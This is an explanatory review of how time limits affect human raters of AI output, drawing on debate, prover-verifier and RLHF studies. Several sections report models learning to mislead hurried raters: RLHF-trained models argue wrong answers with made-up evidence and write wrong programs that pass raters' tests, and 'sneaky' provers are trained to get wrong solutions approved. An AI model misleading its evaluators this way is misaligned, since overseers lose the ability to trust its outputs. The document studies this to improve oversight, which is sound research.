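# Time limits per item in rater studies and in commercial AI annotation

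## Kinds of time limit and what they do to a judgement

Raters, whom much of the industry calls annotators, are people who judge the output of AI systems, for pay or as recruits in a study. Some choose the better of two outputs (a preference comparison), while others decide whether a single output is right or wrong (a correctness judgement). Developers use both kinds of rating to train and test models, and raters often work under time limits. Studies of whether models can mislead raters have allowed anything from 45 seconds to 10 minutes per item, while companies that sell annotation set their own timers and targets. The limits in studies and in commercial work are hard to compare because "five minutes per item" can describe several different arrangements.

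The standard way to train a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe the usual steps in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs. They train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings, since asking a person about every output would cost too much. Then they adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. The rater is the only check on whether an answer is true. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer with a confident, tidy argument, and a rater who is short of time accepts it. The reward model learns to score such answers highly, and training makes them more common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in such data. The remedies it lists include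 fact-checking and expert labels, which both take time.

Randomly scattered bad ratings may do limited harm. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted the labels used to train reward models and found that the reward signal fell by half only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were corrupted. The models' accuracy on pairs of answers, which is the usual check on a reward model, hardly changed over that range. But the errors that raters miss are unlikely to be random. If they cluster on one recognisable kind of output, the model being trained can learn to produce it.

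### The clocks

Under a hard cap, the material disappears or the task closes when time runs out, and the rater has to answer with whatever they have worked out by then. An average estimated time (AET) is a softer limit based on how long a vendor or client expects a task to take. Vendors use it as a target and sometimes as the time they pay for. In a survey by the Communications Workers of America (CWA) union, more than half of the workers with an AET felt it was often too short for accurate work. A throughput quota is a required number of items per hour or shift.

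Task expiry resembles a hard cap, but its usual purpose is to free up work that someone has abandoned. Amazon's *HIT attributes*, a documentation page for the Mechanical Turk marketplace, gives the example of a task that expires after 300 seconds and goes to another worker. Amazon advises customers to leave enough time for a worker who runs into difficulties. The research platform Prolific shows participants an intended completion time and a longer maximum. According to Prolific's *Why does my submission show as timed-out?*, researchers typically do not pay people who exceed the maximum, even those who finished the work but had not yet clicked submit.

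Finally, an employer may log handling time, the time a rater spends on each item, without attaching a rule to it. Handling time becomes a target as soon as a manager acts on it. The logs also need careful interpretation because, as Yin, Suri and Gray (2018) point out in *Running Out of Time*, a worker can have a task open in the browser while doing something else.

A hypothetical example shows why the differences matter. A rater has twelve answers to check, of which eight are easy and need three minutes each, and four are hard and need nine minutes each. The total is 60 minutes, an average of five per answer.

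With a hard cap of five minutes, the rater finishes the easy answers in 24 minutes, is cut off four minutes early on every hard one, and is done after 44 minutes. The rater can't spend the 16 minutes left over on the hard answers. With a five-minute average, or a quota of 12 items an hour, the rater can, and every item gets the time it needs. Expiry at 15 minutes would change nothing. Expiry at five would be worse than the cap, because a rater still reading at 4:50 has to choose between guessing and not being paid.

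The average and the quota also cause problems when items vary in difficulty. If the hard answers come first, the rater has finished only four items after 36 minutes, when seven are needed to keep up with the quota, and can't know that easier ones are coming. If the batch contains six hard answers and six easy ones, the work takes 72 minutes. A rater on a quota must cut 12 minutes but can choose where. A rater paid by AET can take the full 72 minutes but earns only 60 minutes' pay.

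So a cap limits time on the hard items, which is presumably where the errors are. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, a review of timed testing, lists a similar effect among the possible drawbacks of time pressure, which may shorten responses selectively on difficult questions and for able people.

People may make little use of the freedom to move time between items. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) tested this with a task modelled on passport control. Students decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, while an on-screen gauge showed whether they were ahead of or behind a target average, set between 1 and 10 seconds per pair. They could fall behind on a difficult pair and catch up later. At the tightest target, one second per pair, accuracy was slightly lower on trials where people were speeding up (73.8%) than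 where they were slowing down (77.1%). At looser targets, people left most of the allowed time unused. In a follow-up, *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) found that participants took about three seconds per pair on average when the target allowed eight. The students may have lacked motivation, or may not have realised how often they were wrong.

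### When a limit binds

A time limit is binding when many raters would have taken longer without it. Judging this requires comparing the limit with the time people take when nobody hurries them. In *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, Heitz (2014) similarly advises experimenters that deadlines that are too long have little or no effect, and deadlines that are too short produce guessing.

Yin and colleagues found that a one-minute limit barely affected accuracy on a task that took less than 30 seconds on average. Mechanical Turk workers read product reviews of 150 to 200 words and marked each as positive or negative. Some had one minute per review, others an hour and others a whole day. Workers with more time kept tasks open for longer, partly, it seems, because they could take breaks in the middle. In the second of two experiments, accuracy was 88.9% with a minute and 89.4% with a day, a difference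 well within chance.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) deliberately set a tight time limit in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*. People in a pilot took a median of 6.9 seconds to decide whether a news headline was true, so the main study gave half of its 760 participants six seconds per headline. Participants with the limit were 69.6% accurate, compared with 72.7% for those without one. By contrast, the limit of a minute per product review was loose.

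Counting the raters who hit the limit can understate its effect. Heitz notes that people who know a deadline in advance can adjust before the item appears. A rater who knows that the page will close at three minutes may skim from the first line and finish in two and a half.

### The speed-accuracy curve

A rater judging correctness can make two kinds of error, accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. If 40 of 100 outputs are wrong and a rater accepts 10 of those 40, the false positive rate is 25%, regardless of how the rater judges the 60 correct outputs.

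Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, can model both mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems for cues that something is wrong. In the model, each output arouses some suspicion in the rater. The levels of suspicion form one bell curve for right outputs and another for wrong ones. The curves overlap, but wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines the rater's sensitivity, written d', as the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At d' = 0 the rater cannot tell wrong from right. The rater rejects an output when their suspicion exceeds a threshold, which an unbiased rater sets halfway between the centres.

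(The vocabulary is a trap here. Signal detection treats the error as the thing to find, so an error that slips through is a "miss". In studies of raters, the same event is a false positive.)

Sensitivity grows with time, quickly at first and then hardly at all. Psychologists commonly describe this speed-accuracy trade-off with an equation that *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* credits to Wickelgren:

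d'(t) = L(1 − exp(−b(t − t0))) for t above t0, and 0 before that.

Here t is the time the rater has spent on the item, and L is the ceiling, the best sensitivity this person can reach on this task with unlimited time. The intercept t0 is the moment when the rater first has any basis for an answer; any answer before then is a guess. The rate b sets how fast the rater approaches the ceiling after t0. At time t0 + 1/b, the rater has reached about 63% of the ceiling, as *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* explains.

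With the invented values L = 2, b = 0.5 per minute and t0 = 1 minute, the landmark falls at three minutes, where d' = 2(1 − exp(−1)), or about 1.26. At ten minutes d' is about 1.98. For an unbiased rater, the share of errors missed is the area under a standard normal curve below −d'/2, which is about 26% at three minutes and 16% at ten.

Raising the limit from two minutes to three lowers the misses from 35% to 26%, nearly as large a gain as the next seven minutes bring. Beyond ten minutes, more time barely helps, because even a rater with unlimited time misses 16%. The intercept, t0, can matter more than the rate. If a longer text to read before judging raises t0 from one minute to three, a rater with a three-minute cap can only guess, and a five-minute cap produces as many misses as a three-minute cap did before.

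All this is an extrapolation, because the experiments behind the curve mostly involve quick decisions. Heitz describes one in which people identified a letter under deadlines of 200 to 700 milliseconds. Someone checking a program may find nothing for six minutes and then suddenly see the bug, which looks more like a step than a smooth curve. A smooth curve is plausible as an average over many raters and items, but its parameters would have to be estimated from data on the task itself.

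### Accepting by default

Time pressure may also shift a rater's threshold for accepting an output. A rater who doesn't have time to finish checking still has to answer. If their habitual answer is "looks fine", they accept more wrong outputs, even though they can tell correct outputs from wrong ones as well as before.

The criterion, c, measures this. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives the formulas d' = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]. For raters, H is the share of wrong outputs they reject, F is the share of right outputs they reject, and Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. An unbiased rater has c = 0, and a positive c means a lean towards accepting. The share of missed errors is the part of the bell curve below c − d'/2. The table uses the invented values from above and adds a moderate lean of c = 0.5.

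| Minutes on the item | d' | Errors missed, unbiased rater | Errors missed, rater who leans towards accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 35% | 54% |
| 3 | 1.26 | 26% | 45% |
| 5 | 1.73 | 19% | 36% |
| 10 | 1.98 | 16% | 31% |

In this example, a rater who takes ten minutes and leans towards accepting misses more errors than an unbiased rater who takes three. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. At ten minutes, the bias nearly doubles the missed errors but cuts the share of right outputs that the rater rejects from 16% to 7%. If only one output in five is wrong, accuracy therefore rises from 84% to 88%. Benk and Miller observed a broadly similar shift in word puzzles, though the interface caused it, not a time limit. Participants who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to confirm a theme than those who worked alone, but sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

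The decision-making models that Heitz reviews can explain why time pressure strengthens a default. In these models, people gather evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, here "accept" and "reject". Under time pressure they bring the boundaries closer together, so chance fluctuations decide more of the cases and sensitivity falls. If a rater starts a little nearer to "accept", that head start covers a larger share of the distance when the boundaries are close together. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, simulated people with a biased starting point made more extreme choices when the boundaries narrowed. The work itself can create such a head start. The experiments in *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* found that people drifted over a session towards whichever option they had chosen most often, and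 a rater who sees mostly good outputs will mostly have chosen "accept".

The evidence that time pressure moves the threshold is weaker than the evidence that it lowers sensitivity. In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, students leaned further towards "same person", the accepting answer at a passport desk, when the target time fell from six seconds to four. Their first experiment found no significant effect of pressure on the threshold. Sultan and colleagues also found no significant effect, and their participants already leaned towards calling headlines false. People do not always lean towards accepting AI output either. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), where 70% of the AI answers were correct, people accepted significantly more than 70% with one kind of supporting tool and significantly fewer with another.

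Time on the job had a steadier effect than time per item. Over the five blocks of Fysh and Bindemann's first experiment, the share of mismatched faces that students caught fell from 74% to 53%, with no significant change in sensitivity. The students became more inclined to answer "same person", whether the time targets were getting shorter or longer. A longer limit per item would not obviously correct this. A study must report how often raters reject correct outputs, as well as their false positive rate, to show whether they are poor at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones or too inclined to accept both.

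## Studies that gave judges 45 to 120 seconds

The shortest time limits in research on human oversight of AI go back to *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test with multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming. They collected stories and articles of up to 6,000 words, mostly science fiction, and paid experienced writers to create questions with four possible answers. They devised a procedure called speed validation to find out which questions a skimmer could get right.

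A worker on Mechanical Turk first read the question and the four answers, with no time limit. The worker then pressed a button to see the text for 40 seconds and could skim it or search for keywords. After that, the worker had five more seconds to choose an answer, and a blank counted as wrong. Five workers tried each question. If most of them failed and untimed readers succeeded, the question went into the "hard" half of the collection and its writer earned a bonus.

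Workers got 48.2% of the questions right this way, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who read the whole text at their own pace agreed with the accepted answers 91.2% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because their own votes helped decide the accepted answers, but the majority vote of three new readers still agreed with those answers 93.5% of the time.

The limit was clearly too short for workers to read the whole passage, and they were told this in the instructions. Its effect changed during data collection. Timed accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because workers got better at searching. Over the same period, the writers were getting feedback on how to make their questions harder.

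### Ninety seconds to judge a debate

Time limits went from testing questions to testing oversight through an idea called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person who can't check the answer directly decides between them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tried out a first step towards this with human writers in place of the AI systems. They needed raters (called judges in the debate literature) who could not readily work out the truth. They could have used technical text that only experts can follow, but they chose stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY, in which anyone could find the answer given enough time, and set a time limit too short for raters to read them. The limit stood in for a gap in knowledge, since a rater who had read the story would have had little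 use for arguments about it.

The 194 raters, again from Mechanical Turk, chose between a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. They could study the question and both answers for as long as they liked. Then they had 90 seconds with the story, after which everything disappeared and they had 30 seconds to finalise their choice. Each question came with the story alone, with the story and short quotations the writers had picked to support each answer, or with the story, the quotations and a written argument for each side. Every rater worked under all three conditions in turn, but never saw the same question twice.

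Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

Most raters answered before the 90 seconds were up. The median time was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with quotations added, and 57 with both quotations and arguments. Raters may not have taken all the time they needed, even though the limit does not look binding. The two arguments gave them up to 1,000 more characters to read but raised the median by only three seconds, so raters must have skipped the arguments or spent less time on something else. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 raters said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them partway, mostly out of mistrust.

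Raters also had a financial reason to hurry. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer, so someone who was right 65% of the time made an average of 41 cents a question. At a minute per question, that is $24.60 an hour. At 90 seconds per question, the same rater would have made $22 an hour even if every answer was right. As long as more questions were available, a rater who cared about hourly earnings had no reason to use all the time allowed, whatever the limit was.

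Parrish and colleagues found no correlation between a rater's average time and average accuracy. This is weak evidence about how more time would affect any one rater, because some raters may be slow because they are careful and others because they are struggling, and the effects on accuracy could cancel out.

Varying the limit is a better test, and the researchers did this in a pilot with a separate pool of 55 raters. They began with 60 seconds, but several people who saw arguments said they didn't have time to read them. In the next round, the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the questions, and in the final round they compared 90 seconds with 120. Accuracy hardly changed. The longer limits helped most when raters had only the story, which suggested to the researchers that the arguments were useless for some reason other than a lack of reading time.

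They still found the limit more artificial than they would have liked. They also worried that even 120 seconds might be too short, in which case people may have rushed just as much as they did with 60. They thought this less likely because they would have expected rushing to produce bigger differences between raters, and because accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90.

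Their doubt probably deserves more weight than they gave it. Nobody reads a 5,000-word story in two minutes, so raters had to skim under all three limits. No round compared 60 seconds directly with 120. The pilot shows that skimming for slightly longer doesn't help much, but not that time makes no difference.

### Five minutes, and then no clock

The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and chose its time limit more carefully, by first measuring how long people take when they aren't rushed. In a pilot, 32 freelancers judged from the quotations, some with arguments and some without. They judged again after a second round of material, and a third time with the story open for up to five minutes. Only the third judgement had a limit. The more accurate half of the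 group took a median of 73 seconds on the first judgement, 56 on the second and 117 on the third.

The first and third of those medians add up to more than three minutes, while the Mechanical Turk raters had spent 57 seconds on the arguments, the quotations and the story together. The comparison is loose, because the freelancers were more carefully selected and paid differently, and medians don't strictly add. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the 90-second cap, the piece rate or both had kept the Mechanical Turk raters from taking as long as they needed.

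For the main experiment, the researchers allowed five minutes per judgement. In the pilot, three quarters of judgements had taken no more than 101 seconds for the first material and 195 seconds for the story, and the researchers added these two times to set the limit. Arguments still did not help. When raters could abstain but had little incentive to, 81% of the answers they gave were right with quotations alone and 78% with arguments as well. The difference was not significant. The earlier, tighter limit was therefore probably not why arguments had failed to help the first time, even if it lowered accuracy overall.

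A month later, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used the same collection of stories with a five-minute limit. Their study followed a design called sandwiching, in which researchers pick a task that an AI model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then use the experts' answers to check whether they succeeded. One of the study's two tasks used exam questions that require specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY stories, which Bowman and colleagues say ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The participants were capable of understanding these stories, so the researchers used the time limit to make them non-experts.

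The five-minute limit worked on four of the five participants, who averaged 49% on their own, close to guessing, and 77% when they could question the model. The fifth scored 89% alone, close to expert level, and seems to have been an unusually fast reader, so the effect of a time limit can vary widely between people. The researchers left this person out of the results because someone who can read the story in five minutes can't stand in for someone who knows less than the model, and they acknowledged that this creates a selection effect.

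The time limit also seems to have changed how participants checked the model. On the exam questions, which had no timer, they learned to ask the model about each possible answer in a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between to expose inconsistencies. They cleared it twice per question on average. With the timed stories, they cleared it once in ten questions and had shorter conversations, which Bowman and colleagues attribute largely to the limit.

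The table uses these experiments to show accuracy against time for one kind of material. Its last column adjusts for lucky guesses by assuming that a rater either knows the answer or picks at random.

| Time with the story | Possible answers | Accuracy | Share of answers known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds, and 5 to answer (Pang and colleagues) | 4 | 48.2% | 31% |
| 90 seconds, and 30 to answer (Parrish and colleagues, story alone) | 2 | 68.0% | 36% |
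| 5 minutes (Bowman and colleagues, four participants without the model) | 4 | 48.6% | 31% |
| No limit (Pang and colleagues, individual readers) | 4 | 91.2% | 88% |

The adjustment is crude, and the people and incentives differed from row to row, but the pattern is clear. Raters gained almost nothing between 45 seconds and five minutes, and a great deal somewhere beyond that. Accuracy seems to stay low while people skim and search, then jump once they have had time to read the story, rather than follow the smooth speed-accuracy curve. The speed-reader fits this pattern, having made that jump within the five minutes. If this is right, the limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds were all too short to reach the jump, and the agreement between their results is not evidence of what would happen with ten or twenty minutes.

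Wen and colleagues later cited the single-turn debate study in support of their own limit of three minutes per answer. Other researchers gave up the clock and hid the story instead. In the experiment by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the raters never saw the text. They saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine, and they decided for themselves when to stop. Time had a price, however. The score for each debate was

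S = log2(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the rater finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the rater chose to continue. Another round was worth having only if the rater expected it to raise log2(p) by more than 0.05, which means, for example, going from 80% to about 83% confidence in the right answer. The score affected a place on a leaderboard and not the raters' pay, which was hourly.

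Debate did help under these conditions. Raters were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half of the sessions. The debaters were people, most of them from a university debating team. Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and a single adviser when they used GPT-4 as the debater. It is hard to say how much of the improvement over the earlier experiments came from removing the time limit, since the debates were also longer and interactive, and the raters could ask questions.

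Raters were free to continue, but they did not always take enough time. In a third of their mistakes, they had stopped too soon, either after one round or right after changing their minds, before the debaters could answer their latest reasoning. The earlier time limit also affected the choice of questions, because all of them came from the hard half of QuALITY, the questions that most people had failed in 45 seconds.

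Later debate studies relied even less on time limits. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also withheld the source text from its 30 human raters, and limited transcripts to 900 words to reduce their workload. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) withheld nothing and relied on a real difference in ability, with Claude Opus 4.5 debating little-known scientific developments in front of non-experts. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. None of this research varied the time per item, so it cannot show how a time limit affects raters, but it does show that researchers now have other ways to create a rater who knows less than the model.

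### Forty-five seconds to check a maths solution

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a 45-second limit on much shorter texts in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They studied how easily people can check a model's written solutions to grade-school maths problems, which they call legibility. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. The model got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it worked through each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible.

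To measure the effect on people, the researchers asked 75 contractors, whom they call trainers, to judge whether solutions were correct. A trainer clicked to start, saw a problem and a solution, and had a strict 45 seconds to mark the solution true or false. That time included reading the problem, whereas raters in the debate experiments could read the question before the clock started. A sample task contains roughly 240 words plus a long string of sums. In the instructions, the researchers prohibited scratch paper and calculators, warned trainers that they might not have time to read or assess everything ("this is by design"), and told them to guess from what they had read if time ran out.

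The researchers collected 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per trainer. They limited each trainer to four hours of work to guard against practice effects and fatigue, and excluded four trainers who did no better than chance. The rest could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones in the model's output from before this training. They were less accurate on the trained model's solutions and took longer to reach a correct verdict. Accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where a developer would most want a human check.

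At least some trainers must have needed more than 45 seconds for some solutions, since the instructions allowed for that. The experiment had no comparison group with more time, so the drop in accuracy has two possible explanations. If the main change was that solutions got longer, trainers got through less of each one in 45 seconds, and two minutes might have restored their accuracy. This would have shifted the whole speed-accuracy curve to the right. If the main change was that solutions became unintelligible, the highest accuracy trainers could reach fell, and extra time would have helped little. Both probably happened, with length perhaps mattering more in the earlier samples and unintelligibility in the later ones.

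The instructions asked trainers to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but the researchers' automatic grader marked a solution correct if its final answer was right. A trainer who rejected a solution with incoherent steps and a correct final answer arguably followed the instructions, yet the rejection would presumably count as an error. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from sensible rejections rather than from wrong solutions that trainers accepted. Kirchner and colleagues describe overall accuracy on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, which does not separate the two.

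Under the 45-second cap, raters have all the information they need but too little time to work through it, on problems that most adults could check in a few minutes. The cap in the debate experiments instead kept information from the rater. The 45-second cap appears to stand in for the difficulty of judging a solution that is beyond the rater's ability. It does so imperfectly, because a hurried rater may catch an obvious error in the second line and miss an equally obvious one in the last, while a rater who is out of their depth reads to the end and misses subtle errors.

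Kirchner and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. They had a small model, the verifier, predict whether solutions were correct, and trained a larger model to play two roles. In the helpful role, they rewarded it for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that got the same rating. Over successive rounds, human trainers became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct, although the model trained only for correctness still solved more problems.

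The sneaky solutions matter more for whether AI models can mislead raters, but the human evidence on them is weaker. The researchers report that people became worse at judging these solutions as the model's training went on. That result comes from an earlier pilot with only ten trainers, who had one minute per solution. Over a month, they saw the solutions in the order of the training rounds that produced them, so any change in the trainers themselves would look like a change in the solutions. The researchers label the pilot as potentially flawed. If the trainers got better with practice, the real decline was steeper than the measured one, but if they got tired or bored, there may have been no decline at all. The main experiment, which had a 45-second limit and random assignment, did not include the sneaky solutions.

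Later work has built on the training method more than on the human test. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites the result for raters under time pressure as an established finding. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) removed nearly all of the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, against 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for a model trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had done. Kim and Lee ran no trials with people, so it is unknown whether a person with 45 seconds, or with five minutes, would find the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

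Some researchers replace the time-limited human judge with a weaker AI model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses one to imitate a person overseeing a stronger system, but notes that the gap between people and superhuman AI may produce different kinds of failures.

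## The study that gave raters three minutes per answer and ten per program

Wen and colleagues gave human raters longer limits, with three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten minutes to judge a short program. Their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, tested whether ordinary RLHF produces a misleading model when nobody intends it. Earlier researchers had made models misleading on purpose, for example by instructing them to deceive people.

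### The models and the raters

The reading task used stories from QuALITY that averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used algorithm problems from APPS, which the model had to solve in Python. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which check it against inputs with known results. Each problem has 34 tests on average.

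The researchers compared models before and after RLHF. The raters who judged these models did not supply the ratings used to train them. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. The "task-specific" one imitated the judgments of people who had evaluated arguments about QuALITY stories, with no time limit, in an earlier debate experiment. The "general" one imitated the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

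The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how their raters worked. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

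For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each did ten practice items, after which the researchers kept 35 and dropped those who were often wrong, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. For the programs, they hired 20 students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, and kept ten. They dropped those who submitted what looked like ChatGPT's answers or wrote careless tests.

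The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset and had raters judge both models' outputs. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which model had produced an output. Both models were right on 100 of the questions, both were wrong on another 100, and only one was right on the remaining 50. The researchers reweighted the results to reflect how often each case occurred.

Raters on the reading task saw the question, the two answers, the model's argument and the story. Raters on the programming task could run the program on tests of their own. All raters used a five-step scale from 0% to 100% to give their confidence that the output was correct. Only confidence above 50% counted as approval, so "not sure" counted as a rejection.

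Raters earned $3 for a correct reading judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Guessing would have earned $2.25 on average, so careful reading could add at most 75 cents per question. For programs, a correct verdict paid $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75% confidence. "Not sure" and a wrong verdict at 75% confidence each paid $2, and a wrong verdict at full confidence paid $1.

These rules reward overconfidence. If p is the probability that a rater's verdict is right, full confidence earns 9p + (1 − p) = 1 + 8p dollars on average, and 75% confidence earns 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. Full confidence therefore pays more whenever p is above one in six. A rater who ran out of time and tossed a coin would average $5 by claiming to be certain, compared with $2 for answering "not sure". Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "not sure", and warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.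 The rules may have led some undecided raters to approve wrong programs, but they applied equally to both models.

### More wrong outputs accepted

RLHF barely improved correctness on either task, but it made raters approve more of the outputs and get more of their verdicts wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
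|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so the comparison is between wrong answers to the same questions. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance on the trained model's answers.

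The table also shows roughly which kind of error increased. Accepting a wrong output raises both approval and the error rate, while rejecting a right one raises the error rate but lowers approval. For programs, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the new errors must have been wrong programs that raters accepted. With the general reward on the reading task, raters accepted more wrong answers (8.4% of all outputs) and rejected slightly fewer right ones (1%). With the task-specific reward, they accepted more wrong answers (10.8%) and rejected more right ones (4.8%). These estimates assume that correctness did not change.

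For the most part, raters seem to have become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If they had only become more willing to accept everything, they would have rejected far fewer right outputs. Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten who judged programs. With only ten people, the last result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

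The raters' written comments help explain what changed. On the reading task, the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued consistently, and raters found its made-up evidence more convincing. On the programming task, the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first.

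### Almost all of the time used

On the reading task, raters used the full three minutes on average for both models. On programs, they averaged 540 of the 600 seconds allowed for the original model and 558 for the trained one. With averages so close to the limit, many judgements must have reached it. If raters who finished early took seven minutes on average, 67% of the judgements of the original model's programs and 77% of those of the trained model's would have lasted the full ten minutes.

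Both limits therefore probably kept raters from taking longer. Raters were paid per item, so they gained nothing by using time they didn't need. The reading figure is still surprising, because an average of three minutes under a three-minute limit means almost no one can have finished much before the limit. In the 90-second debate experiment, the median rater stopped after about a minute. Perhaps the screening removed hasty people, or perhaps raters always found something more to check in a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

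Wen and colleagues report these times to show that raters did not put less effort into judging the trained model. The times do show this, but not how much more time the trained model's outputs needed, because raters had only 60 seconds left to add on programs and none on the reading task. Raters spent 18 extra seconds on the trained model's programs and might have spent much more without a limit.

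### Where the limits came from

Wen and colleagues describe their time limits as "decent yet not redundant" and argue generally that human ratings typically come from people with limited time. They did not take the limits from commercial annotation, and they do not cite the commercial timers that are of similar length.

The paper cites two precedents for its three-minute limit. One is the two-turn debate study by Parrish and colleagues, which allowed five minutes per judgement, compared with 90 seconds in the group's single-turn study. In the two-turn study's pilot, a three-minute limit would have cut short at least a quarter of the judgements that the more accurate raters made with the story open, even though they had already studied the quotations.

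The other precedent is Chatbot Arena. Wen and colleagues describe such feedback as coming from untrained, anonymous users who spend very little time, perhaps a minute. Those users choose how long to spend and have no set limit. They also compare two answers to their own prompt, while the raters in the experiment had to check one answer against a long story.

The study cites Xie, Liu and colleagues (2016), *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis*, for the ten-minute limit. In that earlier study, 207 participants looked for bugs with and without a tool that ranks suspicious lines of code. *Understanding the use of spectrum-based fault localization*, by de Souza, Lauretto and colleagues, says each person did two tasks on standard algorithms, such as quicksort, in which the researchers had planted faults. *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*,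 by Xia, Bao and colleagues, criticises the 2016 study for using toy programs of 17 to 500 lines and only third-year students. Neither summary mentions a time limit, so it is unclear how the ten minutes relate to the 2016 study.

The task also differed, because someone who is debugging knows there is a fault and can stop after finding it, while a rater has to decide whether there is one. A rater who finds no fault still can't be quite sure that there is none. Still, Xie and colleagues found that people who took only a short first look at the code tended to debug less efficiently, which suggests that hurrying makes people work less well.

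Ten minutes is also short compared with the time professionals take to debug software. In the experiment by Xia and colleagues, the 36 professionals took an average of 26 minutes to find and fix a real bug without a tool, and 11 minutes with an accurate one. But they worked on projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines, far larger than a solution to an algorithm problem.

### What a longer limit might have changed

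Raters judged both models under the same time limit, so the limit alone can't explain why they did worse on one of them. The difference came from what the model learned in training. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness and had raters judge them on 160 of the 250 questions. These models became more accurate, and the raters' false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

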